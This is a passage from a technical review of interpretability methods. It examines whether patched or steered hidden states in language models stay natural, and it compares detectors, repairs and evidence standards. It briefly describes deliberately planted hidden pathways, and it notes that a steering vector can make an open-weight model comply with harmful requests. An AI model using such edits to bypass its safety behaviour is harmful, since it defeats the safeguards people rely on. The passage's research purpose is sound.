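When the patch is applied in the MLP, most of its effect depends on a component that provably can't affect anything by itself, and copying the whole layer slightly helps the model give the right answer. The patch also makes the MLP write a strong signal about name order into the residual stream, where it normally writes almost none. When a direction in the residual stream is patched instead, removing the part that the name-copying heads can't read makes little difference. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction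 as faithful to the model's computation, partly because the layer 7 and 8 heads write to it.

They also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even stronger effect than the original. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer had learned. They expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, since such a layer usually receives the signal and can write to the direction that later components read.

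They found the same pattern in factual recall, where patching one MLP direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from "Paris" to "Rome", but patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. This may also explain why a method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition, so the method for finding illusions can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. (Geiger is also an author of the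 conference version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).)

The toy network supports the objection to the definition, because its three coordinates are only one choice of perpendicular axes. Another choice is $(1, -1, 2)$, $(1, -1, -1)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$. The first of these is disconnected, because the output does not depend on it, and the second is dormant, because the natural states never vary along it. With these axes, the signal is carried by $(1, 1, 0)$, the supposedly illusory direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the distinction in the toy network is artificial.

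The test used on the MLP doesn't identify the toy illusion either. Removing the part of $(1, 1, 0)$ that doesn't affect the output leaves a multiple of $(0, 2, 1)$. Patching along that direction gives $(1, 0.8, 1.4)$ and an output of $1.6 + 1.4 = 3$, which is the full effect. By the criterion that exposed the MLP direction, this is evidence against an illusion.

Makelov and colleagues answer that real networks have meaningful boundaries. Rotating the axes to make the MLP direction look natural would mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, and attention heads and MLP layers seem to have different functions. Makelov and colleagues admit that the layer could instead contain two real signals that cancel, as in Grant and colleagues' example, and that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation that would settle the question. But they find it implausible that nearly every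 MLP layer on such a path contains two strong signals that happen to cancel.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives newer evidence on whether these effects are artefacts. It compares learned directions with whole-state patches at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region, across 78 tasks and six small language models. At 16,489 of these combinations, distributed alignment search with its usual training objective had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching. At 4,300, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when the patch could include a second region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input.

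Their explanation starts from the formula above. If $w$ is the gradient of the output, the effects of patching along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the rest move the output the opposite way. Training with an objective that keeps rewarding larger effects will favor such a direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole-state effect at each location, the learned effects were close to that target.

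This partly supports Wu and colleagues, since the training objective creates most of the excess. But that objective is the usual one, and the excess appears in many models and tasks, so it isn't limited to Makelov and colleagues' experiments.

The mechanism can't be identified from the size of the effect alone. In the toy network, patching the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. In GPT-2, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream. The size of the edit doesn't help much either, because a patch along a learned direction never moves the state farther than copying the whole state would.

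The remaining disagreement is mostly about what such an effect is evidence of. Tanyel and Ayvaz quote Wu and colleagues as calling well-supported cases "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". That is reasonable if the claim is that the MLP could carry the name-order signal, but the −8% for the whole layer and the result with random weights are strong evidence against the claim that it does carry the signal on ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues seem right that the formal definition doesn't single out bad explanations, and Makelov and colleagues seem right that a successful patch isn't enough to show that an explanation is good.

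### An algorithm for classifying departures

Grant and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding whether a particular departure is harmless, for cases where harmless means being in the behavioural null-space:

1. Take the edited state $\hat h$ and find its $n$ nearest neighbours among natural states of the intended class.
2. Compute the neighbours' mean $\mu$ and their top $r$ principal directions, the columns of $Q$.
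3. Project the edited state onto this local surface: $\hat h_{\text{proj}} = \mu + QQ^\top(\hat h - \mu)$.
4. Call the remainder the departure: $v = \hat h - \hat h_{\text{proj}}$.
5. Add $v$ to every state $x$ in an evaluation set, and measure the change $\lVert \psi(x + v) - \psi(x) \rVert$.
6. If the largest change is at most a tolerance $\epsilon$, classify the departure as harmless. Otherwise, classify it as harmful.

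Running it on the ReLU circuit shows how much depends on the choices. With $n = 2$ and $r = 1$, both patched states project onto the mean of class A. The departure is $(0, 0, 0, -0.5)$ for $p$ and $(0, 0, 0, 0.5)$ for $q$. With the four natural states as the evaluation set, the results are:

| What $\psi$ returns | Tolerance | $p$ (hidden unit fires) | $q$ (no new unit fires) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision, A or B | No change allowed | Harmless | Harmful |
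| The score | 0.1 | Harmful | Harmful |
| The score | 0.3 | Harmful | Harmless |

If the researcher looks only at decisions, the algorithm gets the two cases backward. The departure of $p$ doesn't change the decision for any natural state, although it turned on the hidden unit in $p$ itself. The departure of $q$ pushes $B_2$ to $(0, 0, 1, 1.5)$, which scores 0.25 and becomes an A. Using the score with a tolerance of 0.3 separates the two cases correctly, but the procedure provides no basis for choosing 0.3.

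This happens because the algorithm tests the departure on natural states and not on the edited state. This also makes it reject some harmless edits. In the sign example, the edit changed $(5, 10)$ to $(5, 2)$. If all the neighbours are at $(5, 10)$, the departure is $(0, -8)$. Adding it to the other natural state, $(1, 2)$, gives $(1, -6)$, which flips the sign. The algorithm therefore classifies the edit as harmful, even though the shift was harmless at $(5, 10)$.

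The evaluation set is also finite, so the algorithm can miss dormant changes, as Grant and colleagues point out. As with planted departures, if 299 independent random contexts show no change, the researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that any change affects less than 1% of such contexts. Changes also remain possible in kinds of context that the researcher didn't sample. The projection counts natural variation as departure if it uses too few principal directions, and it can treat part of the real departure as natural variation if it uses too many.

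Grant and colleagues say the algorithm only approximates harmlessness and isn't guaranteed to work. They also acknowledge that they have no principled method for classifying harmful departures for an arbitrary claim. A "harmless" result is therefore best reported with $\psi$, the contexts and the tolerance.

### Checking which units switch on

A more direct check is to look for the hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues mention audits of ReLU patterns as a possible safeguard but don't develop one. A simple version would record which later units are active on natural runs, list any that become active only after the edit, and reset those units to their natural values to see whether the effect disappears. On the circuit above, this finds $u_3$ for $p$ and no units for $q$.

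In a real model, the list will contain false alarms. GPT-2 small has $12 \times 3072 = 36{,}864$ MLP neurons, and its activation function, GELU, rarely outputs exactly zero, so "active" has to mean something like "above every value in the reference runs". With 999 reference runs, a new natural run would exceed that limit in about 37 neurons on average. The researcher should therefore run the same audit on held-out natural prompts and compare the number of neurons flagged there with the number flagged under the intervention. Resetting the flagged neurons is also an intervention and may put the network in an unnatural state.

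An audit of single neurons misses pathways that exist only in combinations of neurons. In the cancellation example, no unit switches on, but the difference $h_1 - h_2$, which is always zero on natural states, becomes $-2$. Liu and Chen's planted pathways, with each neuron clipped to its natural range, would also pass the audit. If the researcher already knows which direction later components read, as Makelov and colleagues did in the indirect-object task, checking what the edited component writes along that direction can reveal the change.

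Attention weights need a separate check. Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their unedited values, which removed 75% of the learned direction's total effect at the 4,300 locations where only that direction had a significant effect. It removed only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching, summed over all locations. Many of the learned-direction edits at those 4,300 locations therefore apparently work by making later positions attend to a place they would otherwise mostly ignore, which an audit of MLP neurons could easily miss.

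### What a small effect shows

Even when an edit barely changes the output, these checks may still be needed, because the later layers may not be ignoring the departure. In the interim report *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan, a researcher at Apollo Research, described 2024 experiments on GPT-2 small that suggest this caution.

Stefan took residual-stream states from an early layer, at the last token of ten-token texts, and measured how the model's predictions changed as he moved the states in random directions. He did the same with artificial states drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Predictions from the artificial states began to change immediately, while those from real states stayed nearly the same until the state had rotated by about 40 degrees, which at constant length means moving it by 68% of its own length. Stefan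 calls this flat region a plateau.

He also moved real states toward other real states, and the predictions changed sooner than they did for random directions. One proposed explanation is error correction. A network that represents many features in overlapping directions needs to suppress small amounts of interference in each feature. A random move spreads over many features and stays below the suppression threshold in all of them, whereas a move toward a real state concentrates on fewer features and crosses some thresholds earlier.

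The plateau result is the firmer of the two. Stefan later added that an improved baseline, from work with a co-author in September 2024, may largely explain the difference between directions. A March 2026 follow-up, *Finding features in Transformers*, is subtitled "Contrastive directions elicit stronger low-level perturbation responses than baselines". Stefan also warns that the plateaus may have a simpler explanation than error correction.

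On a plateau, a state can move a long way without changing the output much, so a small effect doesn't show that the edited state is natural. An edit that moves the state all the way to another real state can change the output completely, even though the edited state is natural. This is another reason to distrust the rule in *reward-lens* that labels a flagged patch harmless if it barely changes the score.

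It also doesn't show that the departure is in the null-space. A shift that stays just below a threshold has almost no effect alone, but a second edit or a different context can push it over the threshold. In the three-class example, patching raises $y_C$ by 0.5, which has no visible effect until $c$ adds the rest. A gradient measured in the flat region below the threshold would also be close to zero, so it wouldn't show how near the threshold is.

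Plateaus also weaken a common control, in which a researcher shows that an edit of the same length in a random direction has little effect and concludes that the chosen direction is special. Stefan found that the model was much less sensitive to directions drawn uniformly at random than to directions matched to the mean and covariance of natural activations. The uniform control therefore makes almost any direction look special, and a matched control is fairer. To support a claim that an edit is harmless, the researcher can also strengthen the edit until the output changes, repeat this in several contexts, and report how far below that point the original edit was.

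## Bringing an edited state closer to natural ones

When a detector flags an edited state, the researcher can weaken the edit, correct the state afterwards, train the edit to stay near natural states, or steer along a curve instead of a straight line. Most of these methods come from work on controlling models, where the aim is fluent text with some intended trait. An interpretability experiment also requires that the repaired state still contain the intended edit and that later layers process that state the way they process natural ones.

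### Limiting the strength

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) chooses the steering strength separately for each state. The method records hidden states at the last prompt token, for prompts where the model shows the intended behaviour and prompts where it doesn't, and uses the difference of means as the steering vector. It reduces the states with PCA, keeping 40% of the variance, and measures the Mahalanobis distance to the states that show the behaviour. It then sets the strength to the largest $\alpha$ that keeps this distance at or below $\epsilon$, the 95th percentile of the distances for those natural states.

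Let $x$ be the state's position relative to the class mean, after PCA and after rescaling by natural spread, and let $w$ be the steering vector in the same coordinates. The condition $\lVert x + \alpha w \rVert^2 \le \epsilon^2$ is then a quadratic inequality, $a\alpha^2 + b\alpha + c \le 0$, with

$$a = \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad b = 2\,w \cdot x, \qquad c = \lVert x \rVert^2 - \epsilon^2.$$

Its largest solution is

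$$\alpha = \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 - 4ac}}{2a}.$$

For example, take $w = (1, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 2$. A state at $x = (-3, 1)$ gives $\alpha = 3 + \sqrt{3} \approx 4.73$, which moves it to $(1.73, 1)$, at distance 2 from the mean. A state at $(-3, 2.5)$ gives $b^2 - 4ac = -9$, so there is no solution, because the steering line never comes closer than 2.5 to the mean. The method then uses $\alpha = -b/2a = 3$, which moves the state to $(0, 2.5)$, the point on the line nearest the mean but still outside the region. Anyone using the method should report how often edited states remain outside the region.

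When the line does cross the region, the method takes the largest strength allowed, so the state lands exactly on the boundary. All such states score at the natural 95th percentile, which only one natural state in twenty reaches. Each passes the check on its own, but a researcher who compared their scores with natural scores would see that the set is unnatural.

The distance also ignores the directions that PCA discards, which hold 60% of the variance. The reference states come from the last prompt token, but in the text-generation experiments the method also steers generated tokens.

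In those experiments, Vogels and colleagues scored steering so that 1 means it fixed every answer that lacked the intended behaviour. Their method averaged 0.54 over six models and three tasks, compared with 0.32 for a fixed steering strength of 1. Its text was slightly less fluent, with a perplexity of 4.7 against 4.3 (lower is better). On the refusal task, the fixed strength did better on both measures in three of the six models. When they varied the distance threshold on one model, looser thresholds gave slightly better steering. The results support adapting the strength to each state, but they aren't good evidence that the distance limit itself causes the improvement.

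Weakening an edit may not change how it works either. In the ReLU circuit from the previous section, adding the mean difference to $B_1$ flipped the decision through the hidden unit $u_3$. At strength $\alpha$, the three units are

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.25\alpha - 0.5), \quad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\alpha - 0.5), \quad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.5\alpha - 1).$$

As the edit strength $\alpha$ increases, the hidden unit $u_3$ switches on at $\alpha = 2/3$, before either of the others. Below that strength, the edit doesn't cause a flip. Lowering the strength from 1 to 0.7 reduces the distance to the nearest natural state from 0.87 to 0.61, but the flip still happens entirely through $u_3$. No strength up to 1 makes the edit work through the units that natural class-A states use.

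### Denoising the edited state

Luo and colleagues correct the state after steering, using the diffusion model of hidden states described earlier. The idea comes from image editing, where adding noise to a crude edit and then removing it can make the picture realistic while keeping its content. The procedure is:

1. Add the steering vector to the hidden state.
2. Standardise the result to get $\hat z$.
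3. Mix it half and half with Gaussian noise, $z_{0.5} = 0.5\,\hat z + 0.5\,\epsilon$.
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps, lowering the noise level from $t$ to $t'$ each time with $z_{t'} = z_t + \hat u(z_t, t)\,(t' - t)$.
5. Undo the standardisation and continue the forward pass.

Starting from more noise would allow a larger correction but preserve less of the edited state.

They tested this on 500 random autoencoder directions in Llama 8B and on persona vectors, which steer a model toward a character trait. A language model graded the outputs for fluency and how strongly they expressed the concept. In both tests, denoising gave higher concept scores at the same fluency. Sentiment steering in the 1-billion-parameter Llama also improved as the diffusion model's training compute increased. Denoising helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average hidden state.

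In one comparison, text steered with a vector for an "evil" persona scored 34 out of 100 for fluency at strength 2 without denoising, and the same at strength 3 with it. This could be partly because denoising cancels some of the steering. If that were the only reason, the concept scores would also have matched at equal fluency, but they were higher with denoising.

We can calculate how much denoising cancels if natural states are Gaussian and the diffusion model is perfect. Suppose the standardised states have standard deviation $\sigma$ along some principal direction. If $z$ is the edited state's coordinate along it, measured from the mean, solving the denoising equation exactly gives

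$$z_{\text{repaired}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}}\,(z + \epsilon).$$

A natural state stays natural under this formula, since the result has standard deviation $\sigma$ again. For a state shifted by 10 natural standard deviations, the result depends on the direction:

| Natural standard deviation $\sigma$ | Shift left after denoising, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.95 |
| 1 | 7.1 |
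| 0.1 | 1.0 |

In this example, denoising nearly removes a shift along a direction where natural states vary little, but barely reduces one along a direction where they vary a lot. A state can therefore remain far off-distribution after denoising. If the feature under study lies along a direction with little variation, denoising mostly removes the intended edit. A real diffusion model can also learn clusters and curves, so its corrections will be more complicated than those in this example.

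Denoising changes unedited states too. In the example, a natural coordinate with $\sigma = 1$ has a correlation of only 0.71 with its original value after denoising. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that working from a noisy version of the state can lose information. A researcher should therefore compare the denoised edited state with the denoised unedited state, using the same noise for both, so that the difference comes from the edit.

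### Training the intervention to stay close

For learned edits such as distributed alignment search, the researcher can build closeness to natural states into the training. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, from earlier work by Grant. For each swap, they average natural states that have the intended variable values to get a target $h^*$. The loss rewards an edited state for being near the target and pointing in the same direction:

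$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h^*}{\lVert \hat h \rVert\,\lVert h^* \rVert}$$

Adding this term to the usual loss for a 7-billion-parameter language model, at small weights, reduced the earth mover's distance between edited and natural states without changing interchange accuracy.

They studied a modified version in a synthetic task, where it replaced the usual loss altogether. The artificial states have two meaningful coordinates, one with two possible values and the other with five, plus 16 coordinates of pure noise. A small network classifies the states into the ten combinations. The modified loss compares the edited state with the target only within the directions that the learned alignment assigns to each variable. The results, on classes held out from training the alignment, were:

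| Training loss | Earth mover's distance | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (match the expected output) | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| Counterfactual latent | 0.007 | 0.9988 |

The lower distance is unsurprising, because the new loss trains for closeness to natural states. Grant and colleagues also chose the best alignment from this training by earth mover's distance, but chose the best one from the usual training by interchange accuracy. The accuracy is more informative, because the swaps produced the expected answers at least as often as with the usual training, even though the new loss doesn't use the network's outputs.

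They then tested whether closeness helps an alignment transfer. They trained alignments on a group of four classes and tested them on a separate group of four with different spacing. Alignments trained with the new loss transferred better. Across 30 trainings, the distance on the training classes explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new ones:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.99 - 0.34 \times \text{distance}$$

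If the same line applied to the first task, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would raise accuracy by only about 0.9 percentage points. The 30 training runs also aren't fully independent, since they combine three kinds of loss, two groups of classes and five random seeds, and the correlation could partly reflect other differences between the losses. Still, accuracy on new classes is a better test than distance, because a hidden pathway that happens to give the right answers on one group may fail on another.

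Averaging can also produce an unnatural target, as with the component that writes 2 or 6, and the loss then pulls edited states toward that target. In the language model experiment, Grant and colleagues generated a matching input for each swap, so the target could be a single natural state, which seems safer.

### Following a curve

Steering in a straight line between two natural states can pass through unnatural ones. Suppose the states for the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre, far from the state for any day.

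Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared steering along straight lines with steering along curves in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about days, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and about months, letters and ages. They took the hidden state at the last token in layer 28, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged the states for each correct answer. They then fitted a smooth curve through the averages, closing it into a loop for days and months. To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the state with each of 50 points along the curve or the straight line, for up to 50 pairs of answers, with 16 prompts per pair.

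They measured how natural the outputs were by fitting a second curve, through the model's average output probabilities for each answer. At each of the 50 points, they computed the distance from the steered probabilities $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on this curve, $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$, and added the distances up:

| Task | Curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
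| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the totals were 2.8 times as large for straight lines as for curves. Probability moved from each day to the next in order along the curve, but jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line.

However, the two conditions differ in more than the shape of the path. Curve steering changed only the 64 PCA dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's state, whereas straight-line steering replaced the whole state with an average. Losing the rest of the state could explain some of the difference in results. The two paths have the same endpoints within the 64 dimensions, so comparing outputs there would show how much this loss matters. A fairer baseline would follow a straight line within the 64 dimensions and keep the rest of each prompt's state.

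Another experiment, by Wurgaft and colleagues, avoids most of this problem. They took a path along the curve of natural outputs and optimized hidden states to produce it, changing only the first 32 PCA dimensions. The optimization started from a straight line, but the resulting paths bent toward the curve of natural states. They matched that curve with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.78 for days, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines.

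A related experiment shows a side effect of steering along a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100, and the model's predictions for the next number came to match the distribution. The researchers then steered states from lists with a mean of 300 toward those from lists with a mean of 700, aiming for a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. The predictions became much more spread out partway along a straight line but stayed much closer to the intended spread along a fitted curve. A researcher who used the straight line to study how the model represents the mean would have changed its uncertainty as well.

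These results are good evidence for steering along curves, but a point on a fitted curve isn't necessarily a natural state. The curve passes through averages, and the points between Tuesday and Wednesday don't correspond to the answer to any question. The method also requires knowing the order of the values or being able to find it. Wurgaft and colleagues steered only the final answer, in a late layer, and left steering intermediate variables, which interpretability researchers often want to study, to future work.

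### Measuring the intended edit again

Any of these repairs can change the feature that the researcher meant to set, so they need to measure it again in the repaired state. For steering with a vector $v$, a simple measure is the share of the shift that survives:

$$\rho = \frac{v \cdot (\hat h_{\text{repaired}} - h_{\text{repaired}})}{\alpha \lVert v \rVert^2}$$

Here $h_{\text{repaired}}$ is the unedited state after the same repair. If $\rho = 0.2$, the experiment tested an edit a fifth as strong as intended, plus whatever else the repair changed. For a feature that doesn't lie along one direction, the researcher could instead use a classifier trained on natural states, as long as the repair didn't use the same classifier.

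It also helps to measure the effect on the output separately from general damage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, do this with pairs of completions, one that expresses the concept and one that expresses its opposite, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review. If the model gives them probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, the two measures are

$$\text{preference} = \log \frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log \frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}.$$

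Suppose steering gives the two reviews probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, and a repair raises them to 0.30 and 0.10. Utility rises from $-2.2$ to $-0.4$, so the model is much more likely to write one of the two reviews. But preference falls from 2.2 to 1.1, so the repair removes half of the intended effect, which a fluency score alone would not have shown.

Xu and colleagues found that preference at first rises roughly in proportion to strength and later flattens, while utility peaks near zero strength and falls in both directions. They attribute the fall in utility to states moving away from the natural region. Their formulas fit the curves well but are built on this explanation, so the good fit doesn't establish it. Measuring a drop in utility therefore can't replace a detector, and a recovery in utility doesn't show that the state has become natural.

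### Certifying a repair with the score it optimized

After a repair, it is tempting to run the original detector again and report that the state now passes. If the repair used the detector's score, this result has little or no value as evidence. In the method of Vogels and colleagues, every state whose steering line crosses the accepted region passes, whatever else is wrong with it. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are then both zero, and Bayes' rule gives

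$$P(\text{departure} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi \cdot 1}{\pi \cdot 1 + (1 - \pi) \cdot 1} = \pi.$$

The pass does not change the probability of a departure. A low distance after training with a closeness loss has a milder form of this problem. A pass isn't guaranteed in this case, but training may have found edits that the score can't detect, so a detection rate measured on ordinary edits no longer applies.

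The same goes for scoring a denoised state with the diffusion model that denoised it. A second diffusion model trained on the same data would help only a little, because it would probably make similar mistakes. What matters is whether the new detector can catch the departures that the repair is likely to leave:

- After a limit on a PCA-reduced distance, it should score the directions that PCA discarded.
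- After denoising one position at a time, it should check whether the state fits the states at neighbouring positions.
- After curve steering, it should check whether the 64 changed dimensions fit the unchanged rest of the state.

The researcher should fit and calibrate this detector on prompts that were not used in the repair. They also need to measure how often it detects planted departures that have gone through the same repair, since these may be much harder to detect than the originals.

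The second detector also loses its value if the researcher keeps adjusting the repair until it passes. Suppose the detector catches 90% of bad repairs, and the researcher tries ten bad ones. If the detector's misses are independent, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. So the researcher should settle on the repair first and then run the detector once, on new prompts.

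### Fluency and mechanism

Fluent text after a repair shows that the edit does less damage to the model's output, but the output may not have come from the normal mechanism, because hidden pathways can also produce fluent text. A repair can even improve fluency just by removing most of the edit.

Comparing the effect before and after the repair is more informative, as long as the researcher has measured how much of the edit survived. If both the edit and its effect survived, the part of the departure that the repair removed wasn't necessary for the effect. If the edit survived but the effect disappeared, the removed part probably contributed to the effect, although the repair may also have disrupted something else. Applying the repair to natural states that already show the behaviour helps distinguish these explanations, since a repair that only removes departures should leave that behaviour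 intact. If the repair removed the edit itself, the loss of the effect doesn't show whether the original result was an artefact.

Even when both survive, the later layers may still be responding to a departure from natural states that the repair did not remove. The previous section's audits of newly active units and attention weights therefore need to be rerun on the repaired states.

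## What each kind of claim should require

Repairing an edit is worthwhile only if the claim requires natural states, and researchers disagree about when it does. Some argue that interventions can be deliberately unnatural, as lesions and randomised experiments are, and that controls and varied tests support the inference. Others argue that a claim about ordinary computation requires states the network ordinarily reaches. These views mostly concern different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to.

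### The case for unnatural interventions

Causal models put no limit on the values an experimenter can set. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as a chain of equations, one for each hidden layer and one for the output, and treats an intervention as a change to one or more of them. Setting a neuron in the second hidden layer to zero replaces that neuron's equation. The output equation still gives a definite result, even if the neuron is never zero naturally.

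An intervention may also need to leave the natural distribution to separate variables that always agree on it. Suppose two variables in a network, $a$ and $b$, are equal on every real input, and the output $y$ always equals both. We can't tell from natural runs whether the network computes $y$ from $a$ or from $b$. Setting $a = 1$ and $b = 2$ might tell us, but no real input produces that combination. Similarly, if doctors normally give a drug to sicker patients, a trial has to assign it at random to separate the effect of the drug from the effect of being ill.

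Grant and colleagues documented how often interventions leave the natural distribution, but they accept that some should. They say that noising and a method called causal scrubbing deliberately create off-distribution states to test proposed circuits, and that a researcher may want to edit along a supposedly irrelevant direction to check that it is irrelevant. They also think sufficiently large sets of test interventions can be enough for many practical projects.

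Unnatural edits can also find real components. In their 2023 experiments on sentences about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda found that random noise and word swaps identified different sets of attention heads. But every head that either method detected belonged to the circuit that earlier work had found.

### The case for natural states

The comparison with randomised trials fits some interventions better than others. A trial assigns the drug in an unusual way, but the dose is usually one that patients might normally take. Copying a value from another prompt is similar, since the value itself is normal. Multiplying a feature by fifteen is more like giving fifteen times the dose, and the result may be weak evidence about the drug's effects at an ordinary dose.

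The example with $a$ and $b$ also shows what can go wrong. Suppose the network actually computes

$$y = a + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

| Edit | Output after the edit | Natural output at the new value |
|---|---|---|
| Raise $a$ from 1 to 2, with $b = 1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Lower $a$ from 2 to 1, with $b = 2$ | 6 | 1 |
| Raise $b$ from 1 to 2, with $a = 1$ | 6 | 2 |
| Lower $b$ from 2 to 1, with $a = 2$ | 2 | 1 |

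On natural inputs, the ReLU unit is always zero and the network outputs $a$. But raising $b$ has a larger effect than raising $a$, so a researcher who looked only at outputs could easily conclude that the network uses $b$. Holding the unit at zero gives the right answer, $y = a$, after all four edits. The unnatural edits therefore do show whether the network uses $b$ on natural inputs, but only when the researcher also checks how their effects reach the output.

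Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call the missing assumption "pathway exclusivity", meaning that patching doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits. A large patching effect doesn't test this assumption, because the effect could come through such a circuit.

Searching for an edit makes the problem worse. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models containing planted hidden pathways. The search readily found the pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their natural range. On the "he" or "she" task, these pathways supplied most of the decision margin in 81% to nearly 100% of successful edits, depending on the model and the kind of pathway. Because the pathways were planted, these results don't show how often such easy hidden pathways exist.

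To look for hidden pathways in unmodified models, Liu and Chen limited the activations of later MLP neurons to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer. They then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For standard kinds of edit, at most 0.8% of successful edits lost more than a typical natural margin in every model and task. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on subject-verb agreement, where about 30% of successes lost more than that margin when they barred the search from both the direction it would normally find and the states' leading principal component.

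That is encouraging for ordinary patching. But on planted pathways, the same test caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when single neurons left their natural range, and at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. The results for unmodified models are therefore good evidence against pathways that push single neurons out of range, but almost no evidence against pathways that rely only on unusual combinations.

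### Which value to ablate with

The argument over ablation is a smaller version of the same dispute. The methods include zero, mean and resample ablation, as well as optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024. Liu and Chen describe optimal ablation as choosing the ablation values that minimise distortion. In the simplest case, the value is the constant that changes the network's output least on average.

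Take the component that writes 2 or 6 equally often, and suppose later layers simply output the value $v$ that they receive. In a second version of the network, they also contain a unit that is active only between 3 and 5, so the output is $v + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - |v - 4|)$. The table gives the average squared change in the output:

| Ablation | Without the extra unit | With the extra unit |
|---|---|---|
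| Zero | 20 | 20 |
| Mean (4) | 4 | 13 |
| Resample (2 or 6) | 8 | 8 |
| Optimal constant | 4 | 4 |

No constant can do better than 4, the variance of the component's output. Optimal ablation therefore best measures how well the network could do without the component's information. Resample ablation gives 8, because half the time it replaces the right value with a misleading one. Zero ablation adds damage from a value that later layers don't normally receive.

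But optimal ablation can be a poor choice for studying what happens inside the network. With the extra unit, the optimal constant is 3.25, a value that never occurs naturally and that achieves the low score by partly switching on the unit. Resample ablation avoids this problem.

The choice between noise and word swaps matters in real models. In factual recall with GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in MLP-layer importance was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps. In some arithmetic tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda preferred swaps but didn't claim the noise results were illusory.

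Causal scrubbing shows why it can be hard to agree on whether a method is natural. A researcher hypothesizes which parts of a network matter and for what, then replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same. Liu and Chen describe the resampling as a way to keep tests on-distribution, while Grant and colleagues list the method among those that intentionally leave the distribution. Each replacement activation is natural by itself, but the combination usually isn't, so each description is correct for some reference set.

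### A proposed standard

Others have suggested matching claims to evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. It uses Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes letter grades, and a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a checklist. Such a tool can detect a missing check but is less likely to detect a weak one.

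The table below is a proposal for claims that rest on edited hidden states. No journal or conference requires it.

| Claim | Check on the edited states | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "This edit changes behaviour" | None | The effect on new prompts |
| "This direction carries the information" | Class-conditional detector, flagging high and low scores | At least 19 matched control directions |
| "The network uses this on ordinary inputs" | Context-conditional detector with a 95% detection rate for a stated margin, and strengths within the middle 99% of natural values | Detectors at later layers, a unit audit, and prompts that produce the same value naturally |
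| "Nothing else matters", or a safety conclusion | More than any current detector provides | All of the above, and direct tests of the behaviour |

**Changing behaviour.** A claim that an intervention changes behaviour is about the edited network, so it doesn't matter whether the unedited network ever reaches the same states. If a steering vector makes an open-weight model comply with harmful requests, then someone with the weights can make it comply, and researchers don't need an anomaly detector to show this.

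**Carrying information.** For this claim, the detector mainly checks that the edit produced the intended value, by comparing the edited state with natural states that have that value. The control directions should have the same length as the edit and follow the natural covariance, as described earlier. Using 19 controls matches the conventional 5% level, because a chosen direction that was no different from its controls would have a one in twenty chance of having the largest effect.

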